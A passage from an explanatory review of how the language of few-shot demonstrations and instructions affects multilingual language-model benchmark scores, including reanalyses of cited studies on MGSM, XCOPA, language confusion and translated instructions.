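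The change in ranking did not hold up. Both studies tested MGSM in Bengali, Swahili and Thai, and the averages for those three languages are:

| Study | Demonstrations | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | English | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Tu and colleagues | In-language | 72.0 | 65.1 |
| Kirtane and Huang | English | 56.7 | 52.4 |
| Kirtane and Huang | In-language | 61.5 | 61.5 |

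In-language demonstrations favoured Llama 3.1 in one study and Qwen2.5 in the other. Kirtane and Huang's figures are noisier because they set aside most of MGSM for other steps, leaving only 84 test questions per language. They also did not test Telugu, the only language in which the models' ranking had reversed.

The Spanish results are another reason for caution. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 solved 63.6% of the Spanish problems with English demonstrations and 81.2% with Spanish ones. Kirtane and Huang found almost no difference (77.4% and 78.6%). Llama 3.1 can evidently read Spanish, so the 63.6% score probably came from that particular prompt or from how the script extracted answers from the replies. The same fault may have lowered the model's other scores with English demonstrations. The reversal shows that the demonstration language can change a ranking, but it isn't reliable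 evidence about how these two models compare.

### How wide the gap looks

The gap between high- and low-resource languages depends on the setup as well. These are Tu and colleagues' MGSM averages for the same two models, with English included in the high-resource group:

| Setup | Llama 3.1: high, low | Gap | Qwen2.5: high, low | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English demonstrations | 74.1, 57.1 | 17.0 | 86.4, 59.4 | 27.0 |
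| Mixed-language demonstrations | 79.2, 66.0 | 13.2 | 87.0, 59.5 | 27.5 |
| In-language demonstrations | 79.4, 68.5 | 10.9 | 87.3, 60.3 | 27.0 |
| Translate-test | 74.8, 60.0 | 14.8 | 78.6, 63.4 | 15.2 |

Llama 3.1's gap is 6.1 points smaller with in-language demonstrations than with English ones. Both groups of languages improve, the low-resource group more, which is a better result than in the proverb test, where the gap narrowed but every score fell. Qwen2.5's gap barely changes with the language of the demonstrations. It is about two and a half times as wide as Llama 3.1's with in-language demonstrations, but the two gaps are nearly the same under translate-test.

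Translate-test makes the models' scores similar because they all depend on the same translations, which here came from Google's translation service. The six open models' low-resource averages ranged from 32.6 to 68.5 with in-language demonstrations and from 59.9 to 63.4 after translation. Aya Expanse solved about a fifth of the problems in Swahili but 65.2% of the same problems translated from Swahili into English.

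Translation can also lose information that a model needs. On the translated Thai problems, all six models scored between 46.4% and 48.0%, although Qwen2.5 solved 84.4% of the Thai originals with in-language demonstrations. The translated text was probably faulty, since such different models scored so similarly. Scores on the Chinese and Japanese problems also fell, which accounts for much of the change in Qwen2.5's gap. The gap was 11.8 points narrower than with English demonstrations and untranslated questions, and 7.8 of those points came from lower scores in the high-resource languages.

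On XCOPA, translation gave all six open models a higher average on low-resource languages than in-language demonstrations did, with Qwen2.5 rising from 67.7% to 80.5%. Tu and colleagues conclude that translating into English is a good strategy for low-resource languages. The Thai results show that whether translation helps depends on the language and the translation system, even within one benchmark.

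Tu and colleagues also tried the reverse, translating the English demonstrations into the language of the test question instead of translating the question. On MGSM, machine translations worked about as well as professional ones. In the low-resource languages, Llama 3.1 averaged 68.6% with machine translations and 68.5% with professional ones, and Qwen2.5 averaged 59.9% and 60.3%. On XCOPA, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral NeMo scored 1.1 to 2.5 points lower with machine translations. Tu and colleagues describe in-language demonstrations as often impractical because few people can write or translate them, but their results suggest that testers can use a decent translation system instead, at least for school arithmetic.

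### Faults in MGSM itself

MGSM has errors that affect every figure above. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, found mistranslated problems and a widely used scoring script that misread numbers. One German problem asks how many girls are in the scouts, while the English original asks how many are not. On the original data, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. With corrected problems and a better script, it scored 99.6% and 98.4%.

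These faults make most languages look worse than English, but they affect the comparison between high- and low-resource languages less, because German, French and Japanese have bad translations too. Gemma 3 12B is a Google model close in size to the ones Tu and colleagues tested. With the improved script used throughout, its average rose by 5.5 points in MGSM's high-resource languages and 4.4 points in the low-resource ones when the problems were corrected. If Llama 3.1 responded similarly, the errors would not explain the gap between its high- and low-resource scores.

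If the scoring script misreads numbers, scores could change with the language of the demonstrations, because demonstrations influence how a model writes its answer. Gemma 3 27B's score on the original Bengali problems rose from 45.2% to 86.4% once the script could read Bengali digits. A badly translated test question can't explain such a change, since the same question is used with each demonstration language.

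Demonstrations can now do little to improve stronger models' scores on MGSM. After the corrections, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had a gap of at most 2.0 points between their best and worst of the 11 languages. GPT-4o mini had already shown no significant difference on MGSM between English demonstrations and any of the alternatives. Smaller models still have gaps between languages. For example, OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 20B scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili on the corrected problems.

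### Gains that only reach chance

Some of the largest gains in Tu and colleagues' results are weak evidence about language ability. On XCOPA, where guessing scores 50%, Aya Expanse scored 0.0% and Llama 3 8B scored 7.6% on questions in Quechua, an indigenous language of the Andes, when the demonstrations were in English. The likely reason, as with Llama 2-Chat's below-chance score on the same benchmark, is that the scoring script found no usable answer in many replies.

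With Quechua demonstrations, Aya Expanse scored 53.4% and Llama 3 scored 50.4%. Both models gained more than 40 points but only reached the level of guessing. The demonstrations fixed the form of the answers, but there is no sign that either model understood the questions.

Llama 3.1's low-resource average on XCOPA rose from 55.9% with English demonstrations to 71.6% with in-language ones, but two of the seven low-resource languages inflated that gain. Quechua and Haitian Creole accounted for about 60% of it, and both had started far below 50%, the score expected from guessing. Haitian Creole reached 66.2% with in-language demonstrations, so the model was doing more than guessing in that language.

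High-resource languages and stronger models had the same problem. On XL-WiC, a yes-or-no task, GPT-4o mini scored 5.4% in Chinese and 4.1% in Japanese with English demonstrations. In-language demonstrations raised its average over the nine high-resource languages from 47.2% to 72.2%. A reader who saw only the scores with English demonstrations might wrongly conclude that GPT-4o mini could not understand Chinese. This mistake is less likely with MGSM, because a model can rarely guess the right number.

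### Is the test language its own best source?

Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict all this in *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*. They tested every pairing of demonstration language and test language, using 18 languages in all, and found that demonstrations in the test language worked best in only about 24% of cases. English demonstrations worked worst in about 16%.

The seven tasks included MGSM, XCOPA, XNLI and general-knowledge questions, each with four demonstrations. The six models, among them Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, had at most about 4 billion parameters. The demonstrations had the same content in every language, as in Tu and colleagues' study.

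Test languages were their own best source 24% of the time, nearly three times as often as chance would predict. Each had between 7 and 18 possible sources, so if the source made no difference and the winner were random, a language would be its own best source about 9% of the time (7 of the 81 combinations of task and language).

Tu and colleagues' results look similar when counted in the same way. On MGSM, they tried English, French, Chinese, Japanese and in-language demonstrations with eight models in four low-resource languages, which makes 32 cases. In-language demonstrations came first outright in 15 of them (47%), where chance would give 20%. In the other 17, at least one other language did as well or better, even though the study favours in-language demonstrations. In-language demonstrations can have the highest average without coming first in most cases, especially when many languages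 are compared and the differences are small.

The studies also differ in ways that could change the size of the effect. Philippy and colleagues used smaller models, and their published templates are in English, whereas Tu and colleagues changed the label words along with the demonstrations. For MGSM, Philippy and colleagues asked for only the final number, so their demonstrations contained no reasoning for the model to follow. The results are compatible, and together they suggest that the test language is a good default for demonstrations, though often not the best choice.

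Philippy and colleagues' second, more surprising claim is that languages in which models score well tend to be poor sources of demonstrations for other languages. They report a correlation of −0.93, close to the minimum of −1, but most or all of that correlation could come from how they calculated it.

Write $s(i,j)$ for the score in test language $j$ with demonstrations in language $i$, and let there be $n$ languages. The donor score $D(L)$ measures how well language $L$ works as a source, and the recipient score $R(L)$ measures how well models do when tested in it. Both leave out the case in which $L$ is paired with itself:

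$$D(L) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq L} s(L,j), \qquad R(L) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i \neq L} s(i,L)$$

Now suppose that the language of the demonstrations has no effect at all. Every score then depends only on the test language, so $s(i,j) = t_j$. If $T$ is the sum of all the $t_j$, the two scores become

$$R(L) = t_L, \qquad D(L) = \frac{T - t_L}{n-1}$$

If the language of the demonstrations has no effect, a language's donor score falls in a straight line as its recipient score rises, so the correlation is exactly −1. In an invented example of this case, a model scores 80 in English, 70 in Spanish and 60 in Telugu. English gets a donor score of 65, the average of Spanish and Telugu, while Telugu gets 75, the average of English and Spanish. Telugu appears to be the better source only because its average leaves out Telugu itself, the hardest test language.

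A fairer calculation would subtract each test language's average before comparing source languages. Without that step, a correlation of −0.93 is not evidence that strong languages make poor demonstrations.

The same issue affects another of their findings, that similarity between two languages does not predict how well demonstrations transfer. They correlated the similarity of each pair of languages with its score. If scores vary mostly because some test languages are harder than others, that variation could hide a real benefit from similar languages.

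Philippy and colleagues also found that low-resource source languages did better than high-resource ones by 0.12 standard deviations, and that sources in non-Latin scripts did better than those in Latin script by 0.11. They list as a finding that these two advantages strengthen each other, but when they tested for an interaction between script and resources, they found no significant one (p = 0.76).

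Even these small differences may be partly an artefact. If this analysis also left out cases where the demonstrations and the test question were in the same language, low-resource sources would have had an unfair advantage, because their averages would omit a low-scoring test language instead of a high-scoring one. If models score one standard deviation higher when tested in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones, then with 11 languages, as on MGSM, the omission alone would make low-resource sources look better by 0.1 standard deviations, nearly the whole difference that Philippy and colleagues report.

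## What do demonstrations tell a model besides the task?

Demonstrations carry cues about language, and the best documented is which language to answer in. They can also influence which label words a model uses and, in tests of values, which opinions it expresses. Even unrelated foreign sentences in the prompt can raise scores, but mainly for models that had been failing to give usable answers.

The Swahili demonstration about Asha's mangoes shows how to solve an addition problem. It is also written in Latin script in a plain schoolbook style, and it contains an answer in Swahili, the label word *Jibu* and an East African name. Any of these features might affect how a model answers the next question.

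Some of these cues cannot explain the in-language advantage that Tu and colleagues found on MGSM. The problems were the same in every language (Michael still loses golf balls in the Spanish version), so the in-language prompts had no more local names or customs than the English ones. The solutions were all in English, so the prompts contained no hint to reason in another language either. The experiment did not vary register, such as the choice between the formal *Sie* and the informal *du* in German.

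### The language of the answer

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for language confusion, which is when a model answers in a language other than the one the user wanted. The benchmark covers 15 languages in two settings. In the monolingual setting, the model should answer in the language of the prompt, such as Korean. In the cross-lingual setting, the prompt is in English but asks for an answer in another language, such as Korean.

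Their main measure is the line-level pass rate, the share of responses in which every line is in the right language. If $R$ is the set of all responses and $E$ the set with at least one line in a wrong language, then

$$\text{LPR} = \frac{|R \setminus E|}{|R|}$$

An otherwise Korean answer fails if it contains even one English line. If 3 answers in 100 contain such a line, the pass rate is 97%. A language-identification program checks only lines of more than four words, and the pass rate does not depend on whether the answers are correct.

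Marchisio and colleagues tested the effect of demonstrations on Cohere's Command R, in its base and instruction-tuned versions:

| Model and prompt | Monolingual | Cross-lingual |
|---|---|---|
| Base, prompt alone | 86.2 | 1.1 |
| Base, question-and-answer template | 85.3 | 20.9 |
| Base, template and 1 demonstration | 94.1 | 90.7 |
| Base, template and 5 demonstrations | 99.0 | 95.0 |
| Instruction-tuned, no demonstrations | 98.6 | 68.1 |
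| Instruction-tuned, 1 demonstration | 68.3 | 82.9 |

The demonstrations were never in the language the answer should be in, so the base model could not succeed by copying their language. It apparently picked up the more general pattern of answering in the language of the prompt, or in another language if the prompt specifies one. Some of the improvement also came from showing the model that it should answer the prompt. Without demonstrations, it often translated foreign prompts instead.

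In the monolingual setting, the instruction-tuned model already answered in the right language, but one demonstration in another language cut its pass rate by 30 points. The model probably copied the demonstration's language, although the pass rate does not show which wrong language a response was in. In the cross-lingual setting, where the model often ignored the request for another language, the same kind of demonstration helped.

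Training can have much the same effect as demonstrations. When Marchisio and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on English instructions only, its monolingual pass rate fell to 77.8%. When 10% of the data was multilingual, the rate rose to 98.3%, close to the result with five demonstrations. Model developers seem to have made similar changes. Llama 3 70B had a monolingual pass rate of 46.0% without demonstrations, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 99.0%. Nie, Schmid and Schütze found a similar improvement between the 8B versions in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025).

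Philippy and colleagues used the same benchmark to compare demonstration languages, with four demonstrations per prompt and the same six small models as in their accuracy tests. Confusion was more common when the test language used a non-Latin script, but less common when the demonstration language did. Similarity between the two languages made little difference, with every correlation below 0.3. The language pairs that caused confusion varied between models much more than accuracy patterns did, so a demonstration language that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

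The finding about scripts needs some caution because Philippy and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.63 between how much confusion a language causes and how much it suffers, which points the other way. Both results can be true if the correlation is strong among languages that share a type of script, but Philippy and colleagues do not explain the conflict.

### Label words

Older classification models chose among numbered categories that were the same for every language. A prompted model has to write its choice as text. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2024) point out in *The Roles of English in Evaluating Multilingual Language Models* that this label can be a word in some language, a digit or a letter, and that the model may process each differently.

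On XL-WiC, the yes-or-no test of word meanings, Qwen2 7B with English demonstrations scored 68.5% in English and 66.7% in German, but 1.3% in Japanese and 0.8% in Chinese. As with GPT-4o mini on the same test, scores this low suggest that the scoring script did not accept the model's answers, perhaps because they used the Chinese or Japanese word for "yes". Mixed-language demonstrations raised Qwen2 7B's average over nine high-resource languages from 39.8% to 62.1%, close to the 65.1% it scored with demonstrations in the language being tested.

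A change of script cannot be the only cause, because Qwen2 also scored well below 50% in Italian and Danish, which use the same alphabet as English.

### Unrelated sentences in other languages

Tu and colleagues also tested whether foreign text helps even when it is unrelated to the task. They kept the six demonstrations in English and put an unrelated sentence before each one, such as a sentence about how many games a footballer had played for his club. These filler sentences came from FLORES-101, a set of Wikipedia sentences professionally translated into 101 languages.

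The filler was in English, French, Japanese, Chinese or a mix of languages. English filler was the baseline, because any extra sentence lengthens the prompt and may distract the model. English filler alone did change scores, raising Mistral NeMo's MGSM average in low-resource languages by 3.7 points and lowering Llama 3 8B's by 3.2.

Tu and colleagues compared filler in each of three single languages with English filler, across six models and three datasets. Results improved in 44 of the 54 comparisons, and 20 of these improvements were statistically significant. Filler in several languages improved the average in 16 of 18 comparisons, and 9 of these improvements were significant.

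All 20 statistically significant gains from single-language filler were on XCOPA and XL-WiC, where the model picks one of two labels. On MGSM, the only significant change with single-language filler was a drop for Llama 3.1 8B, from 55.9% to 52.1%, when the filler was French. Filler in several languages did help on MGSM in some cases. For example, it raised Mistral NeMo's average from 60.7% to 64.9%.

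The XCOPA averages for low-resource languages suggest an explanation. The first three columns of scores are for English demonstrations.

| Model | No filler | English filler | Multilingual filler | Mixed-language demonstrations, no filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 46.2 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 55.5 | 64.7 | 66.1 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 26.5 | 23.2 | 33.6 | 48.7 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 62.3 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 62.9 |
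| Qwen2 7B | 62.3 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.7 | 64.2 | 65.1 | 64.6 |

Adding unrelated sentences in several languages raised Llama 3.1's score by 9.3 points, almost as much as switching the demonstrations themselves to mixed languages. So at least part of the benefit of multilingual demonstrations on this task does not depend on the examples themselves being in other languages.

But multilingual filler helped a lot only in the top three models. With English demonstrations and no filler, each of those had scored far below 50%, the level of guessing, in at least two languages. The bottom three had scored about 50% or more in every language, and multilingual filler added at most 1.2 points. This suggests that the filler mainly reduced the number of unusable answers. Bringing Llama 3.1 up to 50% in just Quechua and Haitian Creole would have raised its seven-language average by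 6.7 points. Aya Expanse gained 10.4 points but still scored well below guessing, so its gain is not evidence of better understanding.

The filler may work by showing the model foreign text followed by an answer in the usual format. A model that would otherwise have translated or commented on a Quechua question may then be more likely to give just the label. Tu and colleagues did not test this, and their experiment cannot distinguish it from a more general effect, such as foreign text making the model better at processing other languages.

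The filler results also help to separate the effect of language from that of script. French filler produced 7 of the 20 significant gains, as many as Chinese and one more than Japanese. French and English share an alphabet, so the gains did not require an unfamiliar script. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) uses a similar comparison to test for disruption rather than gains. It adds a sentence in Spanish, Hindi or Chinese to a prompt with an English question. The added sentence says that it is irrelevant and should be ignored. Spanish also shares an alphabet with English, so a change of script could not explain any disruption it causes to the English answer.

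On arithmetic, the language of the demonstrations seems to matter more. Tu and colleagues compared English and mixed-language demonstrations, with multilingual filler before both. In their table, the mixed-language version scored higher in 11 of 18 cases and significantly higher in only 5, although they write that it was significantly better in more than half. Three of the five significant gains were on MGSM, each 3.6 points or more. Extra foreign text alone does not explain these gains, though scoring errors could contribute to them.

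### Changing the model's internal state

A language cue can also act without any change to the prompt. Kirtane and Huang tried to give a model the benefit of in-language demonstrations while showing it only English ones. For Swahili, their method works like this:

1. They write out six problems with answers in English, and the same six with the questions in Swahili. Any worked solutions are in English in both versions.
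2. They run both texts through the model. At each of its layers, the model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. The researchers pick one layer and average the hidden states over all the tokens in each text.
3. They subtract the English average from the Swahili average. After repeating this for many pairs of texts, they average the differences to get the language vector, $v$. Because both texts contain the same problems, most of what relates to the problems should cancel out.
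4. At test time, the model gets English demonstrations and a Swahili question. The researchers add the vector to the hidden states $h$ of chosen tokens at that layer, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The model's weights stay the same. For each language, Kirtane and Huang tried 96 combinations of layer, strength and token position on separate validation questions. If none of them helped, they left the model unchanged. These are Llama 3.1 8B's average scores on MGSM in 12 languages:

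| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| English demonstrations | 61.0 |
| with the vector of the most distant language | 62.1 |
| with a random vector | 62.4 |
| with the vector of the closest language | 63.6 |
| with the test language's own vector | 65.9 |
| In-language demonstrations | 68.2 |

The right language's vector recovers 4.9 of the 7.2 points between English and in-language demonstrations, or about two thirds. A random vector of the same size recovers 1.4, perhaps because some of the many settings tried helped by chance. The difference, nearly half of the in-language advantage, depends on using the right language's vector. A related language's vector can also help, though less. Galician scored 73.8% with its own vector, 71.4% with Catalan's, and 64.3% without a vector.

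The 65.9% may be slightly too high. In every language, it matches the best test score among the four token positions that Kirtane and Huang tried. Choosing the position using only the validation questions would probably have missed the best one in some languages. Changing only the hidden states of the demonstrations gives 64.8%, which still recovers about half of the advantage.

The vector may also represent more than language. If it represented language alone, a vector from ordinary translated sentences should work about as well as one from question-and-answer texts. On MGSM, vectors from translated sentences raised the average only to 62.0%, less than random vectors did, and on XNLI they lowered it from 61.4% to 58.9%. Vectors from single question-and-answer pairs raised the MGSM average to 65.7%. Vectors from XNLI, which contains no arithmetic problems, also raised Qwen2.5 7B's MGSM average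 from 73.6% to 77.0%. The helpful vectors may represent something closer to "a question in Swahili with an answer in the expected form" than to "Swahili".

Tu and colleagues identified which of a model's neurons (its individual computing units) were active most often under each type of prompt. In Llama 3.1, the most active neurons for mixed-language and in-language prompts overlapped by 79%, compared with 62% for English and in-language prompts. They think this explains the good results of mixed-language demonstrations.

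The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. The in-language pool combined prompts from all the test languages, so it would resemble mixed-language prompts in any case. Chinese demonstrations overlapped with in-language ones by only 61%, no more than English ones did, yet they raised Llama 3.1's MGSM average in low-resource languages from 57.1% to 63.4%.

### Demonstrations that carry values

The names in a word problem hardly matter in an arithmetic test, but in a test of values, the answers in the demonstrations are themselves opinions and can influence the model's answers. Choenni and Shutova (2024) used this effect deliberately in *Self-Alignment* to bring models' answers closer to those of people in particular countries.

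The researchers used 237 statements based on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and ethics. Each statement has a gap and two options, such as "Religion is ___ to me", with "important" or "unimportant". They first gave each statement without demonstrations and collected ten replies. They then added five demonstrations, which were other statements in the same language, completed with the majority answers from one country where people speak that language. For example, the Romanian demonstrations used the majority answers from Romania, and the English ones used those from the United States.

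With zero-shot prompts in English, Llama 3 8B disagreed with the American majority at least once on 117 statements. When the researchers added the most similarly worded statements as demonstrations, agreement rose on 73% of the 117 statements and fell on 18%. Across five models and 14 languages, the share of statements on which agreement rose ranged from 49% to 76%. The prompts with and without demonstrations were in the same language, so the language of the question cannot explain the change.

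These percentages overstate the overall effect because the researchers left out statements that the model already agreed with every time, and agreement on those could only have fallen. They also did not try another country's answers in the same language, which would have tested more directly whether the model was following the opinions in the prompt. But demonstrations worked better when they resembled the test statement, which suggests that their content mattered. When asked for reasons, Llama 3 often cited a pattern in the earlier statements, such as agreement with religious beliefs.

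This is useful for someone who wants a model to reflect local opinion, but a serious problem for someone comparing the model's own answers across languages. If the Turkish prompts contain typical Turkish opinions and the German prompts typical German ones, part of the difference in the answers comes from the prompts. Translating one set of demonstrations into every language avoids this, but may push every answer towards the views in that set.

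### Confound or elicitation?

A language cue can be seen as a confound, something that varies with the test language and distorts the comparison. It can also be seen as a legitimate part of elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do.

A cue is most clearly a confound when it supplies what the test should measure. If a test checks whether a model will reply in Swahili without help, Swahili demonstrations reveal the answer. Demonstrations that include survey answers do the same in a test of values. But in an arithmetic test, showing the model where to put the final number doesn't show it how to do the arithmetic.

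English demonstrations are a cue too, though testers often treat them as neutral. They are in-language demonstrations for an English test question, but with a Swahili question the model has to handle a change of language as well as the problem. The gap between English and Swahili scores therefore combines any weakness in Swahili with the effect of the mismatch, so part of it may disappear with Swahili demonstrations, as happened with Llama 3.1 on MGSM.

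Poelman and de Lhoneux make a similar argument about English instructions. They distinguish English as a natural language, which a model may or may not understand, from English as an interface, a kind of programming language for getting a model to do a task. One of their examples is AfriMMLU, a test of school knowledge in African languages, which puts an English instruction before questions in languages such as Amharic. The model has to follow the English, switch between scripts, and overlook a grammatical mistake in the instruction. They argue that such a prompt does not precisely measure either understanding of Amharic or performance on the task, and they recommend prompts entirely in the test language or in a natural mix of languages.

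Their recommendation suits a tester who wants to know how well a model understands Amharic, including instructions written in it. It is less suited to a company that wants to sort Amharic news stories by topic and can write the instruction in any language that works. Poelman and de Lhoneux accept the company's aim as reasonable, but object when people present the results as evidence of language understanding.

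Elicitation is the better interpretation when the question is whether a model can do a task in a language at all. Qwen2's score of 0.8% on Chinese word meanings clearly did not measure its knowledge of Chinese, and a prompt that specifies the answer format measures it more accurately. The language vectors also support this interpretation for arithmetic. They raise scores without changing the weights or adding worked examples in the test language to the prompt, which suggests that the model could do more than its scores with English demonstrations showed.

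A high score with a helpful prompt does not predict what a model will do without one. An example can also lower the score. Command R's monolingual pass rate was 98.6% when it saw only the user's prompt, but 68.3% after one example in another language. The model could answer in the right language, but the lower figure is the better guide for a developer whose product always includes such an example.

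## Does zero-shot prompting remove the language problem?

Zero-shot prompting does not remove the language problem. Without demonstrations, the model loses the cues they carry and must rely on the instruction alone to identify the task, and that instruction is also written in a particular language. Switching the instruction from English to the test language can raise or lower a model's score by ten points. Two studies found that the switch usually mattered less when the prompt also contained demonstrations.

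### Two imperfect instructions

For a Swahili arithmetic problem, a tester can write the instruction "solve the problem step by step and end with a number" in English or translate it into Swahili. The English instruction results in a prompt that mixes two languages, which Poelman and de Lhoneux call unnatural and distinguish from code-switching, the way bilingual people mix languages when they talk. A Swahili instruction keeps the prompt in one language, but the score then depends on the quality of the translation.

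*Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (2023) used Google Translate wherever a template did not already exist in the test language, and noted that such translations are generally worse than native wording. It also described English templates as unnatural, because they put English words in the middle of non-English text.

A badly translated instruction does more damage than a badly translated test question. If a translator garbles one question out of 250, the score falls by at most 0.4 percentage points, but a garbled instruction appears in the prompt for all 250.

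### Showing the task instead of explaining it

The best argument for few-shot testing on language grounds is that demonstrations reduce the need for translated instructions. Pomerenke, Nothnagel and Ostermann (2025) relied on this argument in *The AI Language Proficiency Monitor*, a public leaderboard that covers up to 200 languages and tests translation, topic classification, general knowledge, arithmetic and truthfulness. The datasets came without translated instructions, and paying people to translate instructions into so many languages was not feasible. The researchers could have used machine translation, but they expected its errors to affect scores disproportionately. They therefore keep wording to a minimum and put demonstrations in every prompt.

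The argument gets stronger as the number of languages grows. A tester can ask a Japanese colleague to check one instruction, but few teams can do that for 200 languages. Still, Pomerenke and colleagues did not compare their prompts with zero-shot ones, so they give a reason for their choice but don't measure its benefit.

They also rely on machine translation for many of the questions, including arithmetic problems in 73 languages. Translation quality can matter a good deal. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), a model that grades other models' answers was right 68.8% of the time when a strong system had translated the test items and 58.1% when a weak one had. The Monitor's automated runs use only ten questions per model, task and language, so each question is worth ten points.

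### One missing word

Enomoto and colleagues measured what the Monitor did not, although they were asking a different question. One of their tasks was to replace a difficult word in a sentence with a simpler synonym. The English instruction asked for "a simpler Japanese synonym", but Bing Translator dropped the "a", so the Japanese version no longer made clear that one word was enough. Models often replied with a list (five words for "patrol car" in one case), which was marked incorrect.

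These are the scores on the Japanese questions, with no demonstrations and with four. Suzume is a multilingual version of Llama 3.

| Instruction | Suzume 8B | Qwen2 7B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 16.0 → 20.5 | 26.7 → 27.2 | 37.7 → 45.8 |
| Japanese, machine-translated | 7.5 → 17.2 | 4.7 → 26.5 | 24.2 → 42.3 |
| Japanese, edited by a native speaker | 17.0 → 21.8 | 26.5 → 24.9 | 38.1 → 43.7 |

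Qwen2's zero-shot scores with the edited instruction show that it doesn't need English instructions for Japanese. A tester with only the machine translation would have concluded that it does. With four demonstrations, Qwen2 recovered nearly all of the score it had lost with the machine translation, and the other two models recovered most of theirs, presumably because the demonstrations showed answers of the right length.

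### English against natural instructions

Enomoto and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether English instructions really work better, as Lin and colleagues and Ahuja and colleagues had both reported. Those earlier comparisons used test questions or instructions translated from English, so results in the other languages may have been hurt by translationese, the unnatural traits that distinguish translated text from text originally written in a language.

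To see what could go wrong, Enomoto and colleagues translated one of the English instructions from *MEGA* into Japanese with Bing Translator. The translation rendered "alternative" first as "option" and then as "substitute", which made the instruction hard to follow. Ahuja and colleagues had published only their English wording, so this example illustrates the risk but doesn't prove that their own prompt had the same fault.

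To make a fairer comparison, the researchers listed by hand what each instruction had to contain. GPT-4o then wrote the instruction separately in each language from that list, without translating, and checked that the versions had the same content. Native speakers then made the wording natural. The test questions also came from datasets written in the test languages, which were German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese, plus Indonesian and Korean for two of the three tasks.

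The table shows average zero-shot scores for two tasks. In the reading task, the model had to answer a question by copying the answer from a passage.

| Task | Instruction | Suzume 8B | Qwen2 7B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler synonym | English | 27.0 | 44.4 | 48.7 |
| | Test language, natural | 28.3 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| | Test language, machine-translated | 23.3 | 40.6 | 46.1 |
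| Reading | English | 25.5 | 32.3 | 39.5 |
| | Test language, natural | 20.1 | 22.2 | 31.5 |
| | Test language, machine-translated | 18.0 | 18.5 | 32.9 |

For all three models, English instructions score higher on synonyms than the machine-translated ones but lower than the natural ones. Much of English's lead over the machine translations comes from the missing Japanese word. Without Japanese, the machine translations score slightly higher than English for Qwen2 and Mistral NeMo (by 0.8 and 0.2 points), but still 2.4 points lower for Suzume.

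In the reading results, English instructions also beat the natural ones by 5 to 10 points, so translationese cannot explain the lead there. Failure to follow the instruction probably explains much of it. A reply counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly, and 47% to 61% of replies under test-language instructions contained wording that was not in the passage, compared with 27% to 46% under English instructions. The worst case was Suzume in Korean, which used wording from outside the passage in 94% of its replies and scored 2.5%, compared with a score of 25.7% under the English instruction.

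Adding demonstrations removed most of these differences. The table, calculated from the results for each language, gives the score with English instructions minus the score with natural test-language instructions, first zero-shot and then with four demonstrations for the synonym task or five for the reading task.

| Task | Suzume 8B | Qwen2 7B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler synonym | −1.4 → −0.7 | −2.1 → +0.3 | −4.1 → +0.8 |
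| Reading | +5.4 → +1.6 | +10.1 → −0.1 | +8.0 → +2.8 |

The replies themselves also became more alike. On the reading task, Qwen2 gave the same reply under both instructions 37% of the time without demonstrations and 67% with them. (The models sampled their replies with some randomness, so even the same prompt twice would not always have produced the same text.)

Models also answered in the wrong language about twice as often when the instructions were in English. The rates were low, at 3.0% to 4.4% on the reading task, compared with 1.5% to 2.2% otherwise. Qwen2 once answered a Spanish question with the Chinese for "five hours".

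All seven languages in this study have plenty of digital text. Enomoto and colleagues expect translationese to be worse in low-resource languages, but they could not test this because few datasets were originally written in those languages.

### Instructions in 20 languages

A larger study supports the finding that demonstrations make the instruction's language matter less. In *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2026) gave models a social media post and a claim that fact-checkers had already examined, and asked whether the claim was relevant to the post. They used 8,000 pairs across 20 languages, with the post and claim in each pair written in the same language. GPT-4.1 translated the instructions, and native or proficient speakers reviewed the translations.

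They tested two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, with four kinds of prompt. The table shows how much macro-F1 changed when the instruction switched from English to the language of the post. Macro-F1 gives relevant and irrelevant pairs equal weight. The last column shows only the size of the change, not its direction.

| Prompt | Average change | Range over the six models | Average size of change |
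|---|---|---|---|
| Short question only | −4.0 | −9.2 to +1.6 | 4.5 |
| Question and task description | +2.0 | −7.2 to +10.9 | 4.9 |
| Description and ten demonstrations | +1.2 | +0.3 to +4.4 | 1.2 |
| Chain of thought | −1.3 | −6.3 to +5.6 | 3.8 |

The first two rows are both zero-shot, but English instructions give higher average scores in one and lower in the other. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "zero-shot" alone whether the instruction language raised or lowered the scores.

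Vykopal and colleagues conclude that a task description reduces the bias towards English. This is true on average, but only because the models moved in opposite directions. With the description in the language of the post, Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.2 points and Gemma 3 27B gained 10.9, so a comparison of those two models would depend heavily on the language of the description. With demonstrations, five of the six models changed by less than one point.

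Demonstrations made scores depend less on the instruction but did not consistently improve them. With English instructions, adding ten demonstrations to the description lowered the average from 69.1 to 65.6, and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 74.4 to 54.0, though both Gemma models improved by more than 11 points. Demonstrations can therefore make comparisons between instruction languages more stable while understating what some models can do.

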